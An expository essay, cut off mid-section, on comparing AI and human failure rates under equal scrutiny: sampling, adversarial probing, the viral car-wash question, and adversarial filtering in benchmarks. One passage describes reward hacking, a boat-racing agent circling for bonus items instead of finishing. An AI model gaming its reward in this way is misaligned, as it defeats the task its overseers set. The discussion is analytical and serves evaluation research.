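# Matched scrutiny: comparing AI failure rates with human baselines

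## Why the amount of testing changes a failure comparison

Researchers, companies and journalists often judge AI systems by comparing their mistakes with people's. A sound comparison needs a failure rate for each side, which is the number of failures divided by the number of opportunities to fail. But the two sides seldom get equal scrutiny. Millions of users, paid attackers and automated programs probe AI systems and report failures, while the people in the comparison usually answer each question once, with nobody trying to make them fail. Matched scrutiny means giving both sides the same test items, number of attempts, effort to find failures and recording rules, or correcting for the differences.

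Suppose two agents each err on 1% of inputs, and testers try the first 10,000 times and the second 20 times. They should expect about 100 failures from the first and 0.2 from the second, so the second will usually show none. To someone who sees only the collected failures, the first agent will look much worse, although both have the same error rate.

The chance of seeing an agent fail at least once also depends on its failure rate and the number of tries. If each try fails with probability p, independently of the rest, then all n tries succeed with probability (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 1%, the chance of seeing a failure is 18% in 20 tries, 63% in 100 tries, and nearly 100% in 10,000 tries. If p is one in 10,000, the chance is 0.2% in 20 tries and 63% in 10,000 tries.

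According to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), a typical test of a language model contains hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in public use process billions a day. A failure that occurs once in a million queries on average would appear in roughly one of every thousand tests of a thousand queries each, but it would happen about a thousand times in a day of a billion queries.

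The formula also assumes that every input is equally risky, which is rarely true. An agent with an average failure rate of 1% might fail on nearly every input in one small part of its task and on none elsewhere. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* uses this variation to forecast risk. Its method gives each query an "elicitation probability", the chance that the query draws out the unwanted behaviour, and tracks how the highest of these probabilities grow as the number of queries increases. Forecasts made from 900 samples of the risk at 90,000 samples were within a factor of ten of the true risk for 86% of the misuse cases.

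Adversarial probing means choosing inputs because they are likely to cause failure, rather than waiting for a failure to turn up by chance. Suppose good choices raise the chance of failure per try from 1% to 20%. Twenty tries will then find at least one failure 99% of the time, compared with 18% for twenty random tries. A tester who varies the inputs that nearly caused a failure will do better still. Search effort therefore depends as much on how cleverly someone chose inputs as on how many they tried.

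### Four places where scrutiny can differ

Unequal scrutiny can enter a comparison through:

- the items the testers use;
- the number of attempts each side gets;
- the people who stand in for humanity; and
- the failures that anyone records.

The choice of test images can strongly affect a comparison between humans and machines. Ullman and colleagues cropped or blurred photographs step by step until more than half of their human participants could no longer name the object. They then measured the "recognition gap", the drop in correct answers between the smallest recognisable crop and the next step down. The gap was 0.71 for people and 0.14 for machine vision algorithms shown the same crops, and Ullman and colleagues concluded that human vision relies on features the algorithms lack. But they had selected the crops by searching for the point at which *people* fail. Funke, Borowski and colleagues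 (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, ran the same kind of search using a neural network to select the crops, and the network's gap was 0.99. In a separate study that used machine-selected images, people showed only a small gap. Funke and colleagues tested only one network, so the size of the effect may vary, but the original difference clearly depended a good deal on whose failures were used to select the images.

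It is hard to give people and AI systems the same number of attempts. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) note in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* that researchers can repeatedly run an algorithm through many trials without worrying about fatigue. A person asked the same question 10,000 times gets tired and remembers earlier answers, so past a certain point the extra trials measure boredom or practice.

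The human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the task, but studies often don't state the group. Cowley and colleagues complain that some leave out how many people took part or how expert they were. A mismatched baseline can favour either side, and a weak group makes the machine look better. Collins (2024), in *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, gives the example of a 2023 study by Ayers and colleagues, who took 195 medical questions that physicians had answered on Reddit and put them to ChatGPT 3.5. Raters judged 78% of the chatbot's answers good or very good, against 22% of the physicians'. Collins reads such results more as evidence of mediocre human answers than of a capable machine. The physicians were replying to strangers on a forum, so their replies are a poor guide to what they would tell a patient in a clinic.

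Failure records depend on how severe an event must be to be reported and on the rule for calling an answer wrong. Road statistics, for example, include fatal crashes but leave out the driver who drifts across a line and steers back. To examine how answers are judged, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, took 30 items from each of nine published AI tests and gave them to 117 people. On average, participants agreed with the official answers 69.7% of the time. On a test of whether a remark is supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, when guessing would have scored 50%. The remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" was officially "unsupportive", but participants rated it 69 on a scale where 100 meant definitely supportive. A model that sided with them would have been marked wrong. Ying and colleagues deliberately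 chose subjective subjects such as humour and morality, so the average agreement rate does not apply to subjects like arithmetic.

Sometimes there is no agreed rule for what counts as a failure. In *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision*, Lonnqvist, Bornet and colleagues (2021) ask whether a network meant to model human sight should be susceptible to visual illusions. Some people are immune to some illusions, and nobody yet knows which illusions reflect something essential about vision, so a network that isn't susceptible to one could count as a failure or a success.

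### Performance and competence

Counting a failure correctly doesn't explain why it happened. Psychologists separate competence, what a system knows or is able to do, from performance, what it does on a given occasion, a distinction the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced for language. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Infants who drop their toys may seem not to understand gravity, but they stare longer at a puppet show in which an unsupported object floats. This suggests that they expect the object to fall, and that they drop toys because their hands are clumsy.

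In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) applies this reasoning to the strange mistakes of image-recognition networks. Firestone calls a comparison "species-fair" if it allows for the different constraints on humans and machines, and offers three ways to make comparisons fair in this sense.

The first way to make the comparison fairer is to give machines the same limits as humans. Tiny changes to an image file can change a network's answer without people noticing them, but the network receives fine detail that screens and human eyes lose. Elsayed and colleagues processed images through a model of the retina before passing them to several networks. The changes that still fooled those networks also influenced the answers of people who saw the images briefly.

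Researchers can also test humans under a machine's constraints. A network that must choose from a fixed list of labels cannot classify a pattern as meaningless, so Zhou and Firestone gave people the same kind of restricted choice. Their participants picked the network's "wrong" label more often than chance.

In other cases identical conditions would be unfair, so Firestone recommends fitting the task to each side. Researchers who study how different species learn from rewards give water to rodents and stickers to children, because paying a rat in dollars would not test how it learns. Cropping photographs according to each side's own limits follows the same principle.

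Firestone argues that a difference that survives all this is probably deep. His example was judging whether two shapes are the same. Kim and colleagues had trained nine networks on such problems, and the networks performed at or near chance. People needed six examples to learn one of the problems, but the best network learned nothing useful from a million. Neither eyesight nor a restricted choice of answers could explain that difference. But Funke and colleagues then trained a standard network that was deeper than those and pretrained on ordinary photographs, and it reached high accuracy on these problems with 28,000 images. With only 1,000 images, it still found same-or-different problems harder than problems about spatial layout, though people bring a lifetime of visual experience to both kinds.

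Firestone had cautioned that some other test might still reveal the ability, and one did. This case is the reverse of the opening example, and it shows that a report of no successes depends on how hard people looked, just as a report of no failures does.

This framework is less suited to decisions about whether to use a system. Firestone wants to know whether networks resemble minds, and for that purpose it makes sense to discount failures caused by superficial constraints. But if a hospital's diagnostic software misreads a scan, the patient is no better off because the image format caused the error. For decisions about use, what matters is how the system performs under the conditions of use, and the cause of a failure matters mainly because it may suggest a repair.

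### Inflated ideas of human ability

A comparison can go wrong before anyone collects data if its human baseline rests on an assumption about what people can do. In 2013, the philosopher Cameron Buckner coined "anthropofabulation" for the habit of judging other creatures against an exaggerated picture of human ability. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Buckner complains that AI researchers examine machine scores sceptically but apply little of that scepticism to how they choose and score the human equivalent.

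The idea comes from research on animals. *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (Buckner, 2021) describes experiments that compared children with chimpanzees under different conditions. The children sat in a caregiver's lap and interacted with other humans, while the chimpanzees faced strangers of another species through Plexiglas. Researchers overlooked how much support the children were getting because they took human ability for granted.

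Buckner finds similar mistakes in popular criticisms of neural networks. For instance, the claim that networks need vastly more examples than people do depends on what counts as one example. Human vision takes in perhaps ten to twelve images a second, so ten minutes with a new toy supplies some 6,000 to 7,000 views, and the brain replays experiences during sleep. Buckner puts the total in the tens of thousands, rather than the one example we would intuitively count. The estimate is rough, and Buckner concedes that it is hard to decide which features of human learning to include. Still, it shows that exposure, the number of opportunities a learner or agent has had, needs measuring for humans too.

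Another criticism concerns reward hacking, in which a system collects its reward without doing the intended job. In a well-known case, a network trained on a boat-racing game steered in circles to pick up bonus items and never finished the race. Buckner compares this to players of *Fallout 4* who found that building and dismantling copper statues earned a little experience each time, and kept at it for twelve hours straight. Observers blamed the game's designers for the players' behavior, but took the boat's behavior as a sign that the network had understood nothing.

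That comparison exposes a double standard in how people interpret failures, but it doesn't measure how often humans or networks fail. An anecdote about humans is as poor a substitute for a rate as one about machines. We can know that some players exploit a game without knowing how often people do so or whether networks do it more.

*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) extends the argument to language models. By anthropocentric bias they mean, roughly, holding models to human standards without a good reason. One form, "auxiliary oversight", is treating every failure as proof of a missing ability and ignoring other factors that may have caused it. The other, "mechanistic chauvinism", is dismissing a successful method because people would have done the task differently. They also observe that researchers readily warn that a model's good score may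 conceal a lack of competence, but much less often consider that a bad score may conceal competence.

A clear example concerns sentences with nested clauses, where the reader has to match a verb to a distant subject. Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models on these sentences. Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. After seeing a few worked examples, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had been tested on.

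This defence can be overused, since almost any failure can be attributed to some side condition. Millière and Rathkopf discuss a dispute about letter puzzles in which models did worse once the experimenters shuffled the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell took the drop as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version required counting, which the models were bad at for unrelated reasons. A reply like this is most convincing when someone tests it by removing the supposed obstacle and running the comparison again, as Lampinen did.

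### The human reliability argument

*Humans are very reliable agents*, a 2022 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, makes a strong case that people rarely fail catastrophically even though ordinary life tests them on an enormous scale. The United States has about one traffic death per 100 million miles driven. If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, that is one fatal error in 10 billion decisions. Before the pandemic, airlines flew about 40 million flights a year with only a handful of fatal crashes. If a pilot has 100 chances per flight to crash the plane, that is around one fatal crash per billion chances. The post contrasts these rates with those of text-generation models at the research group Redwood Research, which reached 99.997% reliability, or about one failure in 33,000.

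The post offers these figures as rough estimates, and commenters dispute the denominators. One objects that drivers do not make 100 life-or-death decisions per mile, because a later decision can correct most bad ones. The objection is fair, but counting a single decision per mile still gives one death in 100 million decisions, so the machines of 2022 still compare poorly. A better objection is that the text model's numerator counts bad sentences, which are slips, while the human numerator counts only slips that nobody caught in time and that killed someone. Another commenter recalls reading that pilots make about one error every six minutes and have time to notice and fix it. If that is anywhere near right, pilots' error rate is many orders of magnitude higher than their disaster rate.

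Other replies attribute part of human reliability to the surroundings. Engineers have spent a century designing roads and vehicles so that mistakes do less harm, and surgery was far deadlier before better tools and training. There is also a selection effect, a distortion that arises when cases enter a sample because of their outcome. One commenter argues that if people were unreliable at a job, the job would not exist or would have laxer requirements. A defender of the post answers that this makes no difference to an employer, who should not replace people with an AI if the people are reliable within the existing system and the AI is not.

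On the narrow question of rates, the post is persuasive. Deaths on roads and in airliners seldom go unrecorded, so poor record-keeping cannot explain the low numbers, and over billions of decisions even a very rare fatal tendency would have shown itself many times. People fail catastrophically at very low rates on the inputs that ordinary life supplies. (The post's estimate for racial abuse by restaurant staff is shakier, since it assumes that one incident in ten makes the news.)

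The evidence from ordinary human driving does not extend to inputs chosen to cause a failure. Other motorists mostly try to avoid a collision. People routinely try thousands of inputs to find one that makes a piece of software fail, then reset it so that it retains nothing from the attempt and try a slight variation, but nobody tests a human driver this way. A billion ordinary miles may contain very few scenes chosen like this, and the human failure rate on them could be close to the everyday rate or far above it. Comparing an AI system's failures under attack with a commuter's safety record therefore changes the inputs as well as the agent.

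## The car wash question: a viral failure put to 10,000 people

On 15 February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon posted a question about washing a car: "The car wash is 50 meters away. Should I walk or drive?" The user had tried it on four chat assistants (Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral), and all recommended walking. But the car has to be at the car wash, so the sensible answer is to drive. The post drew 943 comments on the technology forum Hacker News, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026). According to IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think*, sceptics took the failure as confirmation that AI isn't very intelligent, while defenders blamed the question for leaving out information.

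A question that spreads this way is selected because a model failed it, so it isn't representative of the questions people ask. Suppose users try 1,000 trick questions on a model and it fails 20 of them. If only those 20 get reposted, readers see nothing but failures, though the model failed only 2% of the full set. The selection also favours people, because a question that baffled readers too would probably not have been funny enough to spread. The car wash question can therefore show that models sometimes miss an obvious requirement, but not how often they do so in ordinary use.

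### The Opper test

Four days after the post, Opper, a company that runs a gateway to many AI models, published a larger test. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich explains that Opper gave 53 models the question with no other instructions, made them choose between "drive" and "walk", and required a written reason. On a single run, 11 models chose to drive, the correct answer. Opper then ran each model ten more times. Five models chose to drive every time, two did so eight times, and GPT-5 did so seven times. Another 12 did so between one and six times, and 33 never did.

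For some models, the single run did not predict the results of the reruns. Perplexity's Sonar answered correctly at first and then failed all ten reruns, while GLM-4.7 failed at first and then got six out of ten. Sonar's one correct answer relied on the strange argument that walking pollutes more than driving because walking burns calories and producing food takes energy. In the reruns it gave much the same argument but concluded that the user should walk. The first answer still counts as a success when only the final choice is scored.

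Many people replied that humans would fail the question too. To find out, Opper had Rapidata, a company that collects human answers through mobile apps, ask 10,000 people the same question with the same two options. Of these, 71.5% chose to drive, fewer than Wunderlich had expected.

Wunderlich writes that people did better than 48 of the 53 models, but the article's table shows that they did better than 46. Five models had perfect scores and two scored eight out of ten, so seven models beat the human score of 71.5%. Forty-eight is the number of models without a perfect score.

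GPT-5 is among the 46 only because 70% is slightly less than 71.5%, and ten runs are too few to support that distinction. For seven successes in ten, the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true rates that fit the result, is about 40% to 89%. The sampling error for the human figure is less than one percentage point either way. By the same confidence interval formula, 43 models are clearly below the human figure and five are too close to it to distinguish. Even the five models with perfect scores could have a true rate as low as 72%. Most of the models did worse than people on this question, but the test provides little evidence about the order of those near the human score.

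### Variation between people and between runs

Wunderlich concludes that GPT-5 answered "about as reliably as the average human", but the survey didn't measure whether any one person would give the same answer again. GPT-5's score comes from ten rollouts, or independent runs of one model on one prompt, so it shows how often that model changes its answer. The human score comes from 10,000 people who each answered once, so it shows only what share of answers were right.

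Two different populations could produce the same 71.5%. In one, 71.5% of people always choose to drive and the rest always choose to walk. In the other, everyone chooses to drive with a probability of 0.715 each time. If Opper had asked everyone ten times, 71.5% of the first population would have got a perfect score, compared with only about 3.5% (0.715^10) of the second.

Evaluators use "pass@1" for the chance that a single rollout is correct and "pass^k" for the chance that k rollouts are all correct. The survey estimates the human equivalent of pass@1 but not of pass^10, so there is no human figure to compare with the finding that only five models were right ten times out of ten. Statistical models can separate differences between people from inconsistency within each person, but only with more than one answer per person.

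The closest match to the human survey is Opper's single run, in which 53 models each answered once and 21% were right. The reruns gave almost the same average, with 106 of 530 answers (20%) correct. But an average over models is odd to compare with an average over people, because Opper's list included 12 models from OpenAI and nine from Anthropic, and mixed small or older models with the newest ones. Someone choosing a model for a job needs that model's own score.

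Repeated runs also use the same wording, and changing the wording can affect results far more than chance does. Jo tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the distance changed to 100 metres. With no added instructions, the model was right in none of 20 runs. When Jo gave it an expert role and told it to set out the situation, task, action and result before answering, it was right in 17. In those 17 runs, it described the task as getting the car to the car wash, whereas in the three failures it described it in terms of the person. Adding details about the user, the car and the occasion raised the score to 20 out of 20.

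The gain did not carry over to longer prompts. A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), tested the same four-step instruction on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The instruction produced 100 correct answers in 100 runs when used alone. Inside two longer prompts of the kind used in a commercial product, it produced none with one prompt and six out of 20 with the other.

Jo also gave the model a second chance by asking how the car would get washed if its owner walked. When the model had failed with no added instructions, it corrected itself 95% of the time. Jo concedes that the follow-up question is a strong hint. Many of the people who chose to walk might have corrected themselves too, but Rapidata asked them only once, with one wording.

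### Inattention and ambiguity

Rapidata finds its participants inside other companies' apps. VentureBeat's *Rapidata emerges to shorten AI model development cycles from months to days* reports that users of apps such as Candy Crush and Duolingo can spend a few seconds giving feedback instead of watching an advertisement. They are not paid. Critics of the survey suspected that many participants had tapped a button without thinking so they could get back to their game.

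Rapidata has published figures that allow a rough check. *Rapidata vs. Prolific* (2026), by Teikari, who works at Rapidata, reports a test of 300 easy questions that asked people to pick the picture matching a line of text. Individual answers from Rapidata's participants were right 91.6% of the time, against 98.0% for a paid panel on the research platform Prolific. If all the Rapidata errors came from random tapping, and half of the random taps were right by luck, then about 17% of the answers were random. If the car wash survey had the same share of random answers, about 76% of the remaining respondents chose to drive.

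If every attentive person had chosen to drive, 57% of all answers would have to have been random. A written riddle may hold people's attention less well than pictures, so the share of careless answers could be well above 17%. Still, random tapping is unlikely to explain most human errors.

Other critics called the question ambiguous, since it never states where the car is. Someone who asks it sincerely presumably has a reason to consider walking, so a cooperative listener might imagine that the car is already at the car wash, which would make "walk" a reasonable answer. This defence would have to apply to the models too, but their written reasons give it little support. Wunderlich reports that the models justified their wrong answers by citing the short distance, fuel and the environment. The survey did not collect reasons from people, so we don't know how many of them had a different situation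 in mind.

### Attentive people also make these errors

A study with attention checks found a human score close to Rapidata's, though this is a coincidence because the questions were different. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) tested people and 46 language models on short everyday scenarios with two possible completions. In one scenario, soup is on a table, someone turns on the stove, and the choice is whether the soup gets warmer or colder. The researchers recruited 162 people online and excluded 20 who failed more than one of five attention checks or averaged less than a second per answer. The remaining 142 were right 71% of the time.

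Small changes in wording caused large changes in accuracy. When coffee was on the table and someone turned on the stove, 79% of people correctly answered that the coffee would get colder. With stew instead of coffee, fewer than 1% answered correctly. Guessing between two options would give a score of about 50%, so it cannot explain the stew result. People seem to have connected stew with a hot stove and overlooked where the stew was, much as models connect a short distance with walking and overlook the car.

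The models tended to struggle with the same scenarios as people. Both groups did well when the soup was on the stove and badly when it was on the table. Across question types, the scores of one model, Gemma 4 12B, had a correlation of 0.89 with human accuracy.

Studdiford and Lupyan then tested a second group of 70 people (49, according to their methods section) and repeated the questions that participants had got wrong. They report that an error on the first attempt raised the likelihood of another error by a factor of 3.84. That figure is hard to interpret, because they describe repeating only the missed questions and don't explain what they compared them with. Some participants also wrote justifications for their wrong answers. The stew result is better evidence that people weren't guessing, since it doesn't depend on the retest.

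This counters the claim that attentive people would hardly ever fail such simple questions. It does not show how many of Rapidata's participants were paying attention. Studdiford and Lupyan also did not include the car wash question, and their participants were paid online workers rather than people interrupted during a game.

The study also shows how much the choice of questions affects the ranking. GPT-5.2 failed the car wash question in all ten of Opper's reruns, while 71.5% of people got it right. On Studdiford and Lupyan's scenarios, the same model scored 87%, DeepSeek-R1 scored 90%, and people scored 71%. The stew question, posted without the others, could serve as a viral example of human failure.

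### Later tests with new questions

The original question had become a poor test by the time IBM published its article. IBM researcher Marina Danilevsky told the article's writer that the viral examples no longer worked because models had learned them. New questions of the same kind avoid this problem, at least for a while.

*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from 2025 and 2026 on 100 pairs of scenarios written for the study. In one scenario in each pair, an unstated requirement rules out the tempting option. In the other, a small edit removes that requirement. For example, someone who only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash can walk there. A model that always recommends driving gets the original question right and the gift card question wrong.

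When the requirement applied, human raters chose the right option 96.5% of the time, and four of the ten models did better. The models did worst on scenarios like the car wash, where an object has to be at the destination. On these they were right 73% of the time on average, compared with 92% to 100% on the other types. GPT-5.4 was right 47% of the time. Asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted, the models chose to drive 46% of the time.

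The human figure of 96.5% is too high, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, because they used the same ratings to choose which scenarios to keep. At least four of the five raters had to agree on the answer, so agreement on every question they kept was at least 80%. If each rater had a 71.5% chance of choosing to drive, as in the Rapidata survey, the car wash question would have had only a 56% chance of getting at least four votes for driving. The raters were also trained and earned $35 an hour, so the figure reflects careful people's answers to questions selected for agreement.

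Models also made errors on the paired versions without the requirement, choosing the cautious option in 12% to 39% of trials, compared with about 10% for the raters. Li and colleagues subtract this rate from the rate of correct answers when the requirement applied. By that measure, only DeepSeek V4 Pro did better than the raters, at 0.876 to their 0.867, and the gap is too small to mean much. Some of Rapidata's participants may also have answered correctly out of habit, since some people drive everywhere and would have chosen to drive for a gift card too.

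Other researchers have used the car wash failure as a model for larger tests. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) has 100 questions about known weaknesses of language models, drawing on the Opper test, online collections of AI failures and some exploratory testing. The best of eight models scored 80.3%. Tang calls the questions trivially easy for humans but acknowledges that the study has no formal human baseline. One question asks whether to walk or drive a rental car back to an agency across the street. Tang asserts that every human sees the answer immediately, which is hard to believe given the Rapidata result. Every model got the same three questions wrong on every run, and without human answers it is difficult to tell whether the models share a blind spot or the questions are faulty.

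In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) selected for failure more directly. They wrote requests with an impossible premise, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and added numbers that suggest a calculation. A strong model then attempted each request. If it recognized the impossible premise, another model rewrote the request to hide the premise better. Only requests that produced a failure could enter the final set of 1,145. Keeping a test item only if one or more chosen models fail it is called adversarial filtering.

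The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8% of the time, and eight models avoided it less than 30% of the time. Wu and colleagues state that they designed the test to expose weaknesses, not to estimate how often those weaknesses occur in everyday use. Their scoring is also stricter than a choice between walking and driving, because a model fails if it points out the impossibility but helps anyway. GLM-5.1 did this in 44% of cases.

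Claude Opus 4.6 took all four of these tests. It answered correctly in all ten of Opper's reruns and on nearly every scenario from Li and colleagues in which the requirement applied. It scored 77.3% on Tang's questions in its standard mode, and 44.5% on Wu and colleagues' questions. The tests differ in subject and scoring, but its score was lowest on the test whose authors had searched hardest for questions that models fail.

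## Humanity's First Exam: a benchmark built from questions models had failed

On 24 November 2026, Google DeepMind released a test of 544 easy questions, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Its name, Humanity's First Exam, plays on Humanity's Last Exam, an earlier test of expert knowledge. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) describes the questions as elementary tasks that humans can easily solve, and reports that even the best models don't solve them every time. But a question could enter the test only if at least one model had failed it. This is called adversarial filtering. Several years earlier, researchers had studied how it distorts scores, using much weaker models.

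### How adversarial filtering works

By 2021, language models were beating the human scores on several standard tests, so researchers wanted harder ones. One approach was to take an existing test and delete the easy items. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied an algorithm for this called AFLite. Their version works as follows:

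1. Choose an adversary, the model that will decide which items are easy. Train it briefly on a sample of the task, then use it to turn every item into a list of numbers.
2. Split the training items at random many times. For each split, fit a simple classifier to the numbers for one part of the items.
3. Have every classifier answer every test item. An item's predictability score is the share of classifiers that get it right.
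4. Delete the test items whose score reaches a set threshold, along with the most predictable training items. Repeat with the remaining items until a round finds too few predictable ones to continue.

For example, with 100 classifiers and a 75% threshold, an item that 80 classifiers get right is deleted and an item that 60 get right stays.

Phang and colleagues ran the algorithm with 18 different adversaries on four tests. Two tests involved judging whether one sentence follows from another, and two were multiple-choice tests of common sense. On one of the sentence tests, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest adversary, no model scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing.

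The ranking of the models also changed with the choice of adversary. Some of this was probably noise, because a few answers can reorder models whose scores are all close to chance. But noise doesn't explain why nearly every model fell several places, and none rose, when the adversary shared its pretrained base (the general-purpose network from which both had been trained).

The filter also favoured disputed items. Five people had labelled each item in the sentence tests, and they agreed less about the items that remained when the adversary was stronger. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether these items were hard, ambiguous or mislabelled. When the answer key is wrong, a model's correct answer is marked as a failure, so a set of questions that models failed will include some bad ones.

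Human writers can also select for questions a model fails. For a test called ANLI, paid workers tried to write items that a model would get wrong, and the model answered them as they worked. The model RoBERTa-Large was the adversary in the second and third rounds. On the items from those rounds, most models scored about as well as guessing, and RoBERTa-Large scored well below that. We'd expect a score below guessing when someone has collected a model's mistakes. Phang and colleagues saw signs of the same effect on AdversarialQA, a reading test built in a similar way, though they could check only two adversary models. They recommend not using the adversary to measure how difficult a test is.

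Newer benchmarks often filter questions with a panel of models instead of one. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, shows that a panel member still can't gain from its own vote. Suppose four models vote, and a question stays if fewer than two of them get it right. Model A's vote matters only when exactly one of the other three is right. In that case, the question stays if A gets it wrong and is removed if A gets it right, so A's vote can never save a question it got right or remove one it got wrong.

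The penalty shrinks as the panel grows. On BigCodeBench, a programming test, Li estimated that voting lowered a model's score by 4.07 points on a panel of eight and by 0.39 points on a panel of 96. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the drop was 6.48 points with eight models and 1.03 with 64. In these estimates, the answers used for voting also counted towards the score. When Li scored the BigCodeBench models on their answers to a differently worded version of the tasks, the penalty was about a third as large.

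### Bad luck and real difficulty

Selecting questions that a model has failed picks up both questions it often gets wrong and questions it usually gets right but happened to miss. Suppose a model faces 1,000 questions. It gets 900 of them right 98% of the time and the other 100 right half the time, so its overall accuracy is 93%. A tester asks each question four times and keeps those with at least one wrong answer. About 70 of the easier questions and 94 of the harder ones will remain.

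The model scores 58% on these 164 questions, based on the answers the tester used to select them. If the tester asks the same questions again, the score will rise to about 70%, although the model hasn't changed. This is regression to the mean, in which results picked for being extreme tend to be less extreme the next time. Most of the 70 easier questions got in because the model made one rare slip on each, which it is unlikely to repeat.

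The filter also raises the share of questions that are hard for the model, from 10% of the original set to 57% of the filtered one, so new answers don't bring the score back to 93%. A retest corrects for luck, but it is still a poor measure of how often the model fails on the original 1,000 questions.

Humanity's Last Exam used a stricter filter. Its makers tested every question on leading models and rejected any that a model could answer, which guaranteed low scores for models like them. When the exam was released in early 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and OpenAI's o1 scored 8%, according to the University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity’s Last Exam* (2026).

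### How Google DeepMind chose the questions

Kelly and colleagues began with posts on X and Reddit where users had shared elementary mistakes by new models, much as the car wash question spread. They added public lists of failures and questions from elementary-level exams to make a pilot set of 500 questions, which they sorted into 23 skills, such as counting objects and following a rule. Even the list of skills therefore partly reflects where people had already seen models fail.

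For each skill, the authors wrote new questions, which they call seeds. They gave each seed to five models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, four times each, and kept it only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. A seed also had to meet three "virality criteria". It had to be easy to explain and solvable without special knowledge, and a strong model's failure on it had to look absurd. They ended up with 321 seeds.

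Requiring one failure in 20 is a mild filter. If each model had a 95% chance of answering correctly, and the errors were independent, at least one of the 20 answers would be wrong 64% of the time. A question could enter the benchmark because the weakest model on the panel made one mistake.

The authors then wrote four variants of each seed, which changed details such as names, layout or the order of clauses but needed the same skill. Each variant also had to cause a failure, this time on a panel of seven models with four tries each. Six seeds dropped out because the authors couldn't produce four such variants. That left 315 families of five questions, which they cut down further:

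| Stage | Families left | Reason for the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Complete families | 315 | |
| Four people answer each seed | 251 | Fewer than three people got the seed right |
| Quality audit | 136 | Ambiguity, a wrong official answer, grading trouble or variants that changed the task |

Finally they dropped one variant from each family, leaving 136 families of four questions.

The audit removed 115 of 251 families, nearly half. In every one of those families, at least three of four people had given the official answer to the seed. Agreement among people therefore wasn't enough to catch the faults, some of which were in the variants. This high fault rate fits what Phang and colleagues found about disputed items.

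Sixteen of the 18 models in the main ranking came out after the authors had finished collecting questions, so the filter did not select for those models' own mistakes. It may still have selected for mistakes they share with older related models. Li found a small effect of this kind on BigCodeBench. When half of an eight-model panel came from one line of models, other models in that line scored 0.66 points lower than they did with a more varied panel.

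Kelly and colleagues also used answers from newer models in the ranking, both during the audit and when choosing which variant to drop in the final cuts. If the audit had not flagged any variant in a family, they dropped a redundant one that models often passed, which would lower scores a little.

Five of the seven panel models later took the finished test, and their accuracy on single answers ranged from 60% to 84.5%. The 18 models in the main ranking scored between 69% and 98%. Most of the 18 are newer and more capable than the panel models, so these scores can't show how much of the difference is due to the filter.

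### The human baseline

Four people answered each seed, and none of them had written or reviewed it. They worked at their own pace with pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, and could not use a calculator, web search or AI. The models had no external tools either. Across the 315 seeds, people gave 1,260 answers and got 80.3% of them right. The median time for a seed was a minute and a half.

On the 136 seeds in the final test, human accuracy was 90.8%. Like the human score in *The Model Says Walk*, that figure is flawed because it comes from the answers the authors used to choose the questions.

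Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, use coin flips to explain the problem. If you flip many fair coins ten times each, keep only those that landed heads every time, and flip those again, about half the new results will be tails. You can't learn this from the first flips, because you used them to pick the coins.

Engstrom and colleagues found this bias in ImageNet-v2, a set of pictures chosen to match an older set, ImageNet, on how readily people accepted each picture's label. In the ratings used to choose the new pictures, people accepted their labels 73% of the time, compared with 71% for the old pictures. In fresh ratings, the figures were 80.7% for the new pictures and 85.2% for the old. Image-recognition models had scored 11.7 points lower on the new pictures, and correcting for the bias left 3.6 points of that drop unexplained.

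The same thing can happen with the exam's human score. Suppose all 315 seeds were equally hard, and each person had an 80.3% chance of solving any of them. Keeping only the seeds with three or four correct answers would raise the recorded accuracy to about 88%, but new raters would still score 80.3%. In reality some seeds were harder than others, so the rule did remove some hard ones. A beta-binomial model, which allows difficulty to vary, gives a rough estimate of 85% for new raters when fitted to the published counts. Confirming that figure would require new answers.

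The two filters also favored questions that models get wrong and people get right. A seed could enter the test only if a model got it wrong, and it was removed if two people got it wrong.

A reviewer examined the 248 wrong human answers and attributed 244 of them to the person rather than the question. In one case, three of four people named a real treaty when asked about an event that had never happened. In another, three of four missed or added a letter when listing the capital letters in a sentence. Neither seed question met the requirement that three people answer correctly, so these human failures do not appear in the finished test.

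Models also make mistakes like the treaty one. In about 8% of their wrong answers, they accepted a false premise or answered the familiar version of a puzzle without noticing a changed detail. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tests for this weakness with 149 altered versions of 25 classic puzzles.

### Different things are hard for people and models

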